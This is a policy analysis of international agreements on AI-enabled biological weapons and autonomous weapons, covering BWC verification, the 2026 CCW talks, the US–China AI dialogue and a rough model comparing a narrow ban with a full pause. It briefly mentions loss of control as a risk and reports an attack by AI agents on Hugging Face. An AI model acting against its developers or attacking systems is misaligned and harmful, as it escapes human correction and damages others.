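Violations are rare, so most of the facilities flagged by even an accurate detection system would be innocent. Suppose there are 10,000 biological facilities in the world and 5 of them are violating the treaty. A system that flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent facilities would flag about 100 innocent facilities and 4 or 5 violators.

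| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Innocent facilities | About 100 | About 9,895 | 9,995 |

The system would flag about 100 compliant sites for every 4 or 5 violators, so a flagged site would have only about a 4% chance of being a violator. For even half the flagged sites to be violators, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.045%.

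With these numbers, a flag can't be treated as proof, but the system would still have cut the list from 10,000 sites to about 104. If inspectors then visited those sites with the same accuracy, and their errors were independent of the system's, about four violators and one innocent site would remain. Independence is a demanding assumption, because an unusual vaccine laboratory might look suspicious both in its purchasing records and during a visit. About a hundred visits would still be manageable for an inspectorate, but the BWC doesn't have one, so for now each false alarm could become a diplomatic accusation.

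The 90% figure is also optimistic. Historians know of only a few secret state programmes since 1972, too few to train a detector or measure its accuracy. A government that knew which signs the system used could also change its behaviour to avoid detection.

Imperfect detection may still deter states from breaking a ban. RAND's (2026) announcement of the biosecurity strategy by Guerra and colleagues describes state programmes as hard to disrupt but more likely to respond to higher costs or greater odds of getting caught. The strategy recommends combining warning signs that look harmless on their own, which would require governments and companies to share information they now keep to themselves.

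### The BWC talks and the 2027 review conference

The parties to the BWC took up verification again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally binding measures". Arms Control Today (2024) lists Russia's 2022 accusations against the United States and Ukraine among the events that revived discussion of verification.

By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had at least provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text of its final report. The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because the group decides by consensus, no paragraph is final until delegates agree on the whole report, and the remaining disputes include trade restrictions and the role of consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes transfer controls as deeply contested, because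 some governments want easier access to biological technology while others insist on their right to refuse exports.

Even if the Biological Weapons Convention's working group agrees on its draft, there would still be no inspectors. The draft would only set up another working group, open to all parties, to develop possible verification measures. The current group's last scheduled session is on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The annual meeting of parties on 14–16 December should then set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The one after that is not due until 2032, so anything negotiators leave unsettled in 2027 could wait until then. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could collapse if the group fails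 to agree.

### What parties can do about a breach

A BWC party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The UN Secretary-General can also order an investigation into the apparent use of a biological weapon, but not into secret development.

Russia invoked Articles V and VI of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Consultations did not resolve the dispute. Only China joined Russia in voting for a Security Council investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Russia's evidence persuaded few governments, but a well-founded complaint against a permanent member could also fail, because that member can veto an investigation.

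A government may also hesitate to publish its evidence. If a spy or an intercepted message revealed the breach, disclosure could cut off the source and make later cheating harder to detect. Coe and Vaynman cite research suggesting that news of one state's cheating may make other states less willing to comply. Britain and the United States first raised Pasechnik's information with Soviet leaders in private. Complaining in private can protect sources and give the violator a chance to correct the breach, but other parties may keep relying on an agreement that a rival is breaking.

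A new treaty could set out the steps for responding to a suspected violation. The suspected state would have a fixed time to explain itself and then to accept a visit from inspectors. If it refused, a large majority of the parties could suspend its voting rights, stop selling it relevant equipment or impose wider sanctions. In 2021 a large majority of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to suspend Syria's voting rights for using chemical weapons. The penalty was mild, but no single government could veto it.

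Retaliation in kind would be a poor response to a biological breach, since a second germ weapon would only increase the danger. Such retaliation is more plausible for autonomous weapons. Armies might suspend some limits while an enemy was violating them, but a treaty should always require them to protect civilians and surrendering soldiers.

### When an unverified ban is still worth having

Inspections are not always necessary. Coe and Vaynman's model gives a condition for a deal to hold when a state remains closed to inspectors and its rival relies on its own intelligence. In slightly simplified notation:

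δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the loss a cheat can expect. S is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the rival could offer as a reward for compliance. λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a project that has not yet succeeded. On the right, G is what the cheat gains from obtaining the weapon, and k is the project's cost. δ is slightly below one and reduces the value of later benefits.

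Suppose S is 10, G is 45 and k is 2, in arbitrary units. The project has a 10% chance of success and the rival has a 20% chance of detecting it. Leaving out δ, the expected loss of 2.8 exceeds the expected net gain of 2.5, so the state complies. If the gain from the weapon were 60, the expected net gain would rise to 4 and the state would cheat. If the gain from the weapon were 20, the expected net gain would be zero, and the deal would hold even if the rival had no intelligence service.

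The model assumes that everyone learns of a new weapon as soon as the project succeeds. This is reasonable for a fleet of warships, but less reasonable for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union concealed for years, or for software that an army could keep secret until a war. If a successful project also has only a 20% chance of being detected, the expected loss in the first example falls from 2.8 to 2, and the state cheats. A hidden weapon is less useful for threatening anyone, which reduces the gain somewhat, but it could still be valuable in a surprise attack.

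A promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is worth making even without inspections, because most governments would gain little by breaking it. Biological weapons also have limited military value for most states, since they act slowly and may infect the attacker's own people. CBW Events gives the BWC a major part of the credit for these weapons not becoming widespread. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' drawbacks, but the treaty at least made it harder for an official or a scientist to propose such a programme openly.

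An unverified ban on all autonomous weapons would be much less stable. In a war with heavy jamming, an army could gain a lot by breaking the ban and might expect to hide the violation. A ban limited to weapons that target people has better prospects because armies would give up less.

Even an unverified ban can influence people inside a country. Legislators can turn it into criminal law, companies can cite it when they refuse a contract, and an engineer who reports a secret project can point to the rule it breaks. These effects are likely to be strongest in open societies, so the ban may restrain some countries more than others. A government that joins such a ban should keep paying for vaccines, disease surveillance and defences against drones, which it would need if a rival cheated.

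## Choosing a forum and winning the states that matter

Governments can negotiate a narrow ban in four main ways: by consensus in the CCW, by majority vote at the UN General Assembly, through a treaty among willing states, or by leaving the first deal to the United States and China. A forum that includes the strongest military powers usually gives each of them a veto, and when other states negotiate a treaty without that veto, those powers usually don't join.

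| Route | Speed | Membership | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus in the CCW | Slow; expert talks began in 2014 and will run until 2028 | 128 states, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel | Can be binding, but any one state can block or dilute it |
| Majority at the General Assembly | Months to several years, once the Assembly sets up a conference | Open to every state, but the main military powers would probably stay out | Binding on states that ratify |
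| Treaty among willing states | Fast; about 14 months for landmines | States that already share the aim | Often the strictest text, but no legal hold on outsiders |
| US–China deal | Quick for a joint statement, much slower for a treaty | Two states, which others could join later | Usually a political promise, but from the two leading AI powers |

### The November 2026 conference

Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. The parties hold a review conference only every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners said they wanted the parties to give negotiators one year to write a protocol.

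After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the parties settled for an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts will do this work and recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the result as the opening of formal negotiations, which overstates what the parties agreed.

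The choice of verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2021 the parties had already agreed to "elaborate" possible measures, with ten days of meetings to do so. In 2023 they told the experts to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Now they have asked for the instrument itself, which is progress, but it took five years, and they still haven't decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

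Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Even if the experts write a strong text, any single party can refuse to make it binding. Supporters of a treaty will lose a prominent advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

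### Who blocked a treaty, and why

Accounts of the conference agree that military powers stopped the seven-state proposal, but they divide the blame differently. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel, and says they objected mainly to binding force. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names only the United States and Russia. In the Associated Press report that WFTV carried, advocacy groups largely blame Russia, although activists also accuse the United States of blocking stronger language.

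Part of the difference may come from confusing obstruction over procedure with opposition to a binding mandate. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled early in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). That would explain why people at the talks were angriest with Russia. But the United States and Israel also opposed a binding mandate, and under the consensus rule one objection is enough to block it, so the seven states would probably still have failed if Russia had cooperated all week.

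None of these accounts lists India among the main opponents, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) named India, Russia, the United States and Israel as primarily responsible for preventing negotiations. India may have changed its position since then, or it may have let other states do the objecting.

| State | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against binding rules; suggested a voluntary code of conduct in 2021 | The laws of war already apply, and armies need room to develop useful weapons |
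| Russia | Against binding rules | Existing law is enough, and a separate UN process would undermine the CCW |
| Israel | Against binding rules | Existing law is enough, and autonomy can make attacks more accurate |
| China | For a ban on use only, with a narrow definition | It wants to prevent unacceptable uses without giving up development |
| India | Against the UN resolution of 2023; has called a binding treaty premature | The CCW, where the main military powers sit, should handle the subject |

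China's position sounds closest to the campaigners', but it would require little of China. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, China described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately and can teach itself to exceed its makers' expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, and a treaty that used this definition could ban it without restricting any drone that China now makes. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China always took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

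Russia's defence of the CCW is hard to take at face value. When Russia voted against the first UN resolution on the subject in 2023, its delegate complained that the text was meant to undermine the CCW and its expert group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Three years later, Russia held up the CCW's conference. It has good reason to prefer a forum where it has a veto.

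The United States has a more specific objection, to rules that other governments could enforce against it. It accepts rules that it can interpret for itself, such as its internal rules on autonomous weapons and the political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that it launched in 2023, which dozens of states have endorsed. Negotiators might therefore get more from the United States by asking for specific procedures, such as testing standards or time limits on attacks, than by asking it to accept "human control" as a legal principle.

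### What the votes at the United Nations show

The General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table lists the votes in the order yes, no, abstain.

| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on states' views from the UN Secretary-General |
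| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | That CCW parties work to complete the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | The Assembly usually votes in December | Negotiation of an instrument |

In 2023 India, Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against the resolution in the First Committee, and China and Israel were among the eight states that abstained. According to Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, Stop Killer Robots complained in 2024 that the resolution did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations urgently. The October 2026 resolution received a similar vote but made a stronger request. The ICRC cited that vote when it urged states to deliver on "the call by 163 states" to negotiate.

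However, support seems to shrink as the request becomes more concrete, so 163 votes do not mean that 163 governments would sign a strict treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in August that supported a legally binding instrument of some kind. About 100 favoured setting binding rules within a fairly short time at the November conference, according to Khaama Press. In September only 76 had expressed support for moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. These figures come from different occasions, and not every UN member belongs to the CCW, so they are only roughly comparable.

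Support can also grow quickly. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. In 2021 only 40 countries had called for any new international law on autonomous weapons. Most of the new supporters are states that neither build these weapons nor expect to soon.

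Votes on related subjects show that some powers firmly resist using the General Assembly as a forum. In December 2025 the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against a resolution on military AI that 167 states supported. The resolution mainly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Such exchanges seem unlikely to have harmed any of the five, so they probably objected to the UN taking up the subject at all.

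On the same day, the Assembly voted 118–9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States voted no, although in 2022 all three had promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. The resolution covered far more than the launch decision and was framed as a measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear powers are reluctant to endorse on a timetable. A government may therefore reject at the UN a principle it has already accepted in its own statements. Nuclear powers would have a better chance of agreeing on a shorter text about the launch decision, negotiated among themselves.

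### How a majority could produce a treaty

A vote in the UN General Assembly does not create treaty law, but the Assembly can set up a conference and let it decide by majority. It approved such a conference for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in December 2016, and 122 states adopted the text in July 2017. No country with nuclear weapons has joined. Human Rights Watch (2021) presents the treaty as evidence that a process can succeed without consensus. The treaty is good evidence that such a process can be fast, but it offers little guidance on how states could restrain the armies that have the weapons.

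The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, offers a better model. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The case suggests that a majority vote can save a treaty negotiated under a consensus rule, and that some hesitant powers may join later.

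CCW parties could also use Article 8 of their own convention, which allows any party to propose a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots explains that a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of the parties agrees, which means 65 of the 128. By September, 70 parties had backed negotiations, more than the required majority. But a government that backs negotiations in a speech may be less willing to sign a letter that forces them on the United States.

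The same article requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore start the negotiation but perhaps not finish it. The attempt might still be worthwhile, because a state would have to block the protocol openly once the text was complete, and supporters could then take that text to the Assembly, as states did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013.

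### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

CCW parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers by consensus in October 1995, with the support of the major powers. The weapons were close to deployment. A Chinese company was advertising one, and the US Army had another ready for production. But no army depended on them, and every army could imagine its own soldiers being blinded. The Red Cross had spent years gathering medical evidence. The month before the protocol was adopted, the Pentagon changed its policy and accepted a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently.

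The protocol also allows the lasers that armies valued. It covers only weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so soldiers may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if a beam accidentally injures somebody's eyes. It forbids states to use or transfer blinding lasers, but not to make or store them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all joined. Because the weapon had so little military value, nobody can say how much of the restraint since then comes from the treaty.

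A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would share some of those conditions. Armies could keep autonomous defences against missiles, much as they kept laser rangefinders. Governments also share an interest in keeping such weapons from spreading. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that, without a prohibition, armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain them more and more easily. But Russia and Ukraine are fighting a war in which jamming gives both sides a daily reason to use more autonomous weapons, and no army in 1995 was under comparable pressure to field a blinding laser. A laser designed to blind also leaves physical traces of its purpose, which a drone's software does not.

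The landmine treaty followed a failure in the CCW, whose parties tightened their rules on mines in May 1996 but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited every government that wanted a ban to conclude one by the end of 1997. Delegates finished the text at Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, notably for mines in Korea, and withdrew its support when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

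Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs (submunitions) over a wide area, after CCW parties failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate a treaty on them. The new process began in February 2007 and produced a treaty in May 2008. The treaty allows some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and attacks a single target by itself. States treated a limited form of autonomy as a way to protect civilians, which makes the treaty an awkward precedent for banning autonomous weapons in general.

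The landmine and cluster munition treaties worked partly because the harm was familiar. Surgeons and mine clearers could point to victims, many of them farmers and children injured long after the fighting. Armies also had other ways to defend a border or strike an airfield. Most of these conditions don't hold for autonomous weapons. Investigators have confirmed few if any deaths from a weapon that chose its own human target, and autonomous weapons are becoming more useful to armies. Campaigners can still rely on the moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill, which many people feel without having seen a victim.

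The landmine and cluster munition treaties had some influence even on countries that never joined. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and the legal trade in mines almost disappeared. The United States, which joined neither treaty, used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades. But war weakened the treaties' influence. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. By early 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by neighbouring Russia, which had never joined it.

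Those withdrawals are the best argument against a treaty among willing states. The members most likely to need autonomous weapons would be those facing an enemy outside the treaty, and they could leave within months. Ukraine would almost certainly stay out from the start. Even so, such a treaty could bind many states in Latin America, Africa and Western Europe, keep their police and armies from buying weapons that hunt people, and stop their companies from exporting them. It would have little effect on a war between major powers.

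### The US–China dialogue

For biology and for AI in general, a treaty with many members would achieve even less without the United States and China. At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the United States rejected any new global structure for governing AI. A year earlier, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had also told the Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI.

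Two days after the 2026 meeting, following President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to the term, but China's statement, as reported in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest.

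The American positions are consistent, because at the UN many governments could vote on rules for companies based in only a few countries. In a bilateral dialogue, nothing happens without American consent. China has backed stronger international rules at the UN, and direct talks give it recognition as an equal in AI.

An incident channel prohibits nothing, but it would be useful in a crisis, for example if an AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital from an American data centre and Beijing had to decide within hours whether the attack was deliberate. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Both agreements came from the fear of a war that neither side wanted, though the hotline did not cause the test ban.

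Earlier US–China talks on AI give reason for modest expectations. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on technology exports. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new dialogue could quickly produce another statement of that kind. It could also take up synthesis screening, which demands little of either side. Limits on AI models would be much harder to agree on, since each government would suspect the other of trying to slow it down.

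### Lewis's conditions for an agreement

Lewis published his case against an agreement on AI-made biological weapons on 31 August 2026, less than a month before the dialogue was announced. He argues that governments can agree on AI only if they share a perception of the threat, they all accept that it needs to be addressed, and only a few of them are negotiating.

Lewis draws the condition of a shared perception of threat from the Cold War, when leaders who remembered the Second World War had just come close to a nuclear one. He is right that this condition is not met today. AI has produced no comparable shock. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face alarmed experts, but it damaged one company and killed nobody. Governments remember COVID-19, which struck both the United States and China, but the two have quarrelled for years over how it began and so do not share a view of the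 danger.

But a frightening crisis is not always necessary. The blinding laser protocol followed no disaster. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them when the United States already had nuclear weapons. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the BWC, and other governments then joined them. States can agree without much fear if they think they are giving up little. Lewis stresses the military drawbacks of biological weapons, which should make a ban easier to accept. But the secret Soviet programme shows that a state can accept a ban and still break it if nobody checks compliance.

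His doubts about whether governments agree that the risk needs attention are now partly out of date. In August he wrote that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. China has since agreed to a dialogue, though that is far from agreeing to any restraints. Lewis also writes that China seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development. That belief is a serious obstacle to a full pause but a much smaller one to a narrow ban, which would let China continue developing its models. Russia has made no comparable move, and Lewis calls its thinking unclear.

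Lewis prefers few participants and thinks the UN is the wrong place to begin. He would also keep company executives from sitting as equals with governments. His preference for a small group fits the November conference, where 128 states needed consensus and a handful blocked it. The landmine treaty is an exception. More than a hundred states agreed on a strict text within a year because no single state could block it. Having many participants causes the most trouble when each has a veto, or when the agreement fails without particular members. Landmine campaigners could proceed without the United States, but a rule for frontier AI models could not work without it.

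A small group would also exclude powers that want to join, which Lewis acknowledges would include Russia, Europe and perhaps India. One solution, suggested by the test ban and the BWC, is for two or three powers to write a short text and then open it to everyone. This is quicker than drafting with many countries, but governments that did not help write the text have less reason to enforce it. France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban, which they saw as a way to preserve other countries' lead. India might see an AI treaty drafted by Washington and Beijing alone the same way.

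Lewis warns that China could enter negotiations mainly to hamper American progress. The danger is greatest in talks about limits on general models, where a delay could change who leads. It is much smaller for DNA screening, because both countries' suppliers would face the same tests and a long negotiation would not slow AI research. Negotiators can reduce the risk further by leaving existing national rules in force while they talk.

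### Matching each ban to a forum

Different states matter for each ban. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions concerns only the nine countries with nuclear weapons, and Russia is the most important one that has not yet made it. The five permanent members of the Security Council could jointly repeat the Lima wording, without the references to disarmament that divided the General Assembly.

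Rules on DNA orders and biological AI models need to cover the main suppliers and developers first, and these are in the United States, China, the EU and Britain. The United States and China could agree on minimum standards, the EU could align its planned law with them, and poorer countries could join in return for affordable screening tools and access to vaccines. Talks on strengthening the BWC would continue separately, since state weapons programmes are a different problem from unscreened DNA sales.

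Autonomous weapons have no such short list, because dozens of countries make attack drones. For now the CCW is the only forum that includes all five reluctant powers and has a mandate to write an instrument. Supporters should use its two years, but they should also decide now what to do if one state refuses a binding protocol in 2028. A credible plan to take the text to the General Assembly would give that state a reason to compromise, because it could no longer stop the treaty by blocking consensus in the CCW.

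Some reluctant states may be willing to join on certain terms. Israel would need clear permission for defences against missiles and drones, which even the ICRC's version would allow. The United States might accept detailed procedures more readily than a general principle. India has less reason to object while the talks stay in the CCW. China would have to accept a definition broad enough to cover weapons that states want to build. Russia is unlikely to accept limits on weapons it is trying to field in Ukraine, at least until that war ends.

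A treaty should therefore not wait for any of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Several of those countries, including the United States, China and India, have not, so thirty years later it is still not in force. A CCW protocol needs the consent of only 20 states to take effect.

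## Comparing a narrow agreement with a full pause

A CCW protocol would enter into force after twenty ratifications, but the number of ratifications doesn't measure how much safer the protocol makes people. To decide whether a narrow ban is worth the effort, or whether it could replace a full pause, a government needs to estimate how much danger each would remove. The estimate can only be rough, but working through it step by step is useful because it shows where people who disagree about a ban differ.

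### Estimating the risk removed

The calculation starts with the size of each danger, meaning the chance of a catastrophe of that kind over a set period, such as ten years. It then multiplies the size by three fractions:

- **Scope:** how much of the danger comes from conduct that the agreement covers.
- **Reach:** how much of that conduct comes from people and governments whom the agreement binds.
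- **Effectiveness:** how much of the danger from those people and governments the rules prevent.

The last step is to subtract displacement, which is any danger that the agreement pushes elsewhere.

risk removed = size × scope × reach × effectiveness − displacement

The table applies this method to a package that combines rules on AI in biology with limits on autonomous weapons. All the inputs are invented for illustration, and displacement is set to zero for now. Points are percentage points.

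| Danger | Size | Scope | Reach | Effectiveness | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 2% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.42 points |
| Autonomous weapons | 1% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 points |
| Loss of control | 5% | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Total | 8% | | | | 0.54 points |

The package removes 0.54 of 8 points, or about 7% of the total. Every fraction for biology is at least a half, but multiplying them together still leaves almost four-fifths of the biological danger in place. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct, has a scope of zero because the package covers only deliberate uses of AI.

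Reach depends on who joins. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that democracies should coordinate their rules on frontier models and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model would threaten people whatever side their government was on. He adds that verification needs to cover the places where the dangers are, which may not be where governments trust one another. If a coalition-only agreement halved biological reach from 0.7 to 0.35, the biological gain would also halve, to 0.21 points.

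The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a clear case of displacement. Negotiators had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how to detect underground ones, so the treaty banned tests everywhere else. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to stop the development of new weapons.

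A ban on specialised biological models could similarly send users to general ones. If a third of the biological gain were lost this way, 0.28 points would remain. A pause can also shift danger elsewhere. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement prohibiting only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI. If these other kinds needed fewer chips, inspectors would find them much harder to police.

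Adding up the points treats all catastrophes as equally bad, which few people believe. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive a disaster caused by misuse, whereas loss of control could be permanent. Anyone who agrees should give the 5% extra weight, which makes the package look even smaller. The method also leaves out the moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill, which would be a reason to ban some autonomous weapons even if they never caused a catastrophe.

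### Which inputs decide the result

Suppose governments have a 40% chance of concluding the package if they try, and a full pause would remove 4 of the 8 points. Trying for the package is then worth 0.4 × 0.54, or 0.216 points on average. Trying for a pause is worth more if its chance of success exceeds 0.216 ÷ 4, or 5.4%.

Varying the inputs requires splitting the pause's 4-point reduction by type of risk. The next table assumes that a pause removes 70% of the loss-of-control risk (3.5 points), a quarter of the biological risk (0.5 points) and none of the risk from autonomous weapons.

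| Change to the inputs | Package removes | Pause removes | Pause is worth more if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 4.00 | 5.4% |
| Package has an 80% chance of being concluded | 0.54 | 4.00 | 10.8% |
| Autonomous weapons 2% | 0.66 | 4.00 | 6.6% |
| Biological scope, reach and effectiveness all 0.9 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 15.8% |
| Biological misuse 0.2% | 0.16 | 3.55 | 1.8% |
| Biological misuse 10% | 2.22 | 6.00 | 14.8% |
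| Loss of control 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.85 | 25.4% |
| Loss of control 20% | 0.54 | 14.50 | 1.5% |

The size of the loss-of-control risk matters most because people disagree about it so widely. Scope, reach and effectiveness can't exceed 1, so even a nearly perfect biological agreement raises the threshold only to about 16%. If the loss-of-control risk is zero, the package removes slightly more risk than the pause (0.54 points against 0.5), so someone who holds that view would have little reason to want a pause.

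The chance of reaching agreement on a pause matters just as much, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. If the chance is 1%, trying for the package is worth about five times as much as trying for the pause, but if it is 20%, trying for the pause is worth nearly four times as much. The comparison matters only if governments lack the diplomats and political attention to try for both.

Published opinions on loss of control give little help in choosing a number, and none of those cited here is based on a record of past cases. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". thezvi quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at something like 40% but says his numbers change from day to day, and the policy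 writer Dean Ball, who expects things to go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence.

Slightly more evidence is available for biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 people with a strong forecasting record. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards.

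On these figures, the safeguards remove 68% of the risk, compared with only 21% under the invented fractions for biology. Using 68% in the calculation would raise the package's total to 1.48 points and the threshold for the pause to 14.8%. But the safeguards went beyond a narrow ban. Besides compulsory screening of DNA orders and protections against misuse, they required developers to keep the weights of frontier models private.

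Forecasts that depend on a future event also deserve caution. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert expected the yearly risk to reach 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. In a later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, but the gap suggests that the 1.5% forecast was too high or that forecasters were slow to take o3's result into account.

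Sceptics would put biological misuse well below 2%. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This is a good argument that few people with the skills for an attack want to carry one out. It is less reassuring if AI gives these skills to many more people, since some people do want to cause mass death, even if they are few.

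### RAND's layered strategy

A safeguard's average effectiveness can hide very different results for different attackers. In a RAND strategy, Steph Guerra and colleagues examined several types of attacker at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and asked where safeguards would slow them down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reprints the main findings. Controls on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources but have no effect on states and other well-equipped groups.

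The next table shows how much this matters. It keeps the biological size, scope and reach from the first table and changes only who the attackers are. The numbers are again invented.

| Attacker | Effectiveness of access controls | Share of risk, case A | Share of risk, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with few resources | 0.8 | 50% | 10% |
| Trained groups | 0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| States | 0 | 30% | 60% |
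| **Average effectiveness** | | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| **Biological risk removed** | | 0.42 points | 0.19 points |

The same agreement removes less than half as much risk in case B. The laboratory trial and Anthropic's misuse cases gave more reason to worry about trained people than about amateurs, so the 0.42 in the first table probably makes an agreement that relies on access controls alone look more effective than it would be.

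RAND proposes combining nine measures that compensate for one another's weaknesses. They include managing access to information and materials, detecting misuse, and deterring it. Detection depends on combining warning signs from AI developers, DNA companies and equipment vendors. No company can build a shared system for this alone, so an international agreement could usefully require one.

RAND relies on deterrence against states, and Owens notes that this includes preparing for epidemics. A government has less to gain from releasing a virus if its enemy can contain the outbreak quickly.

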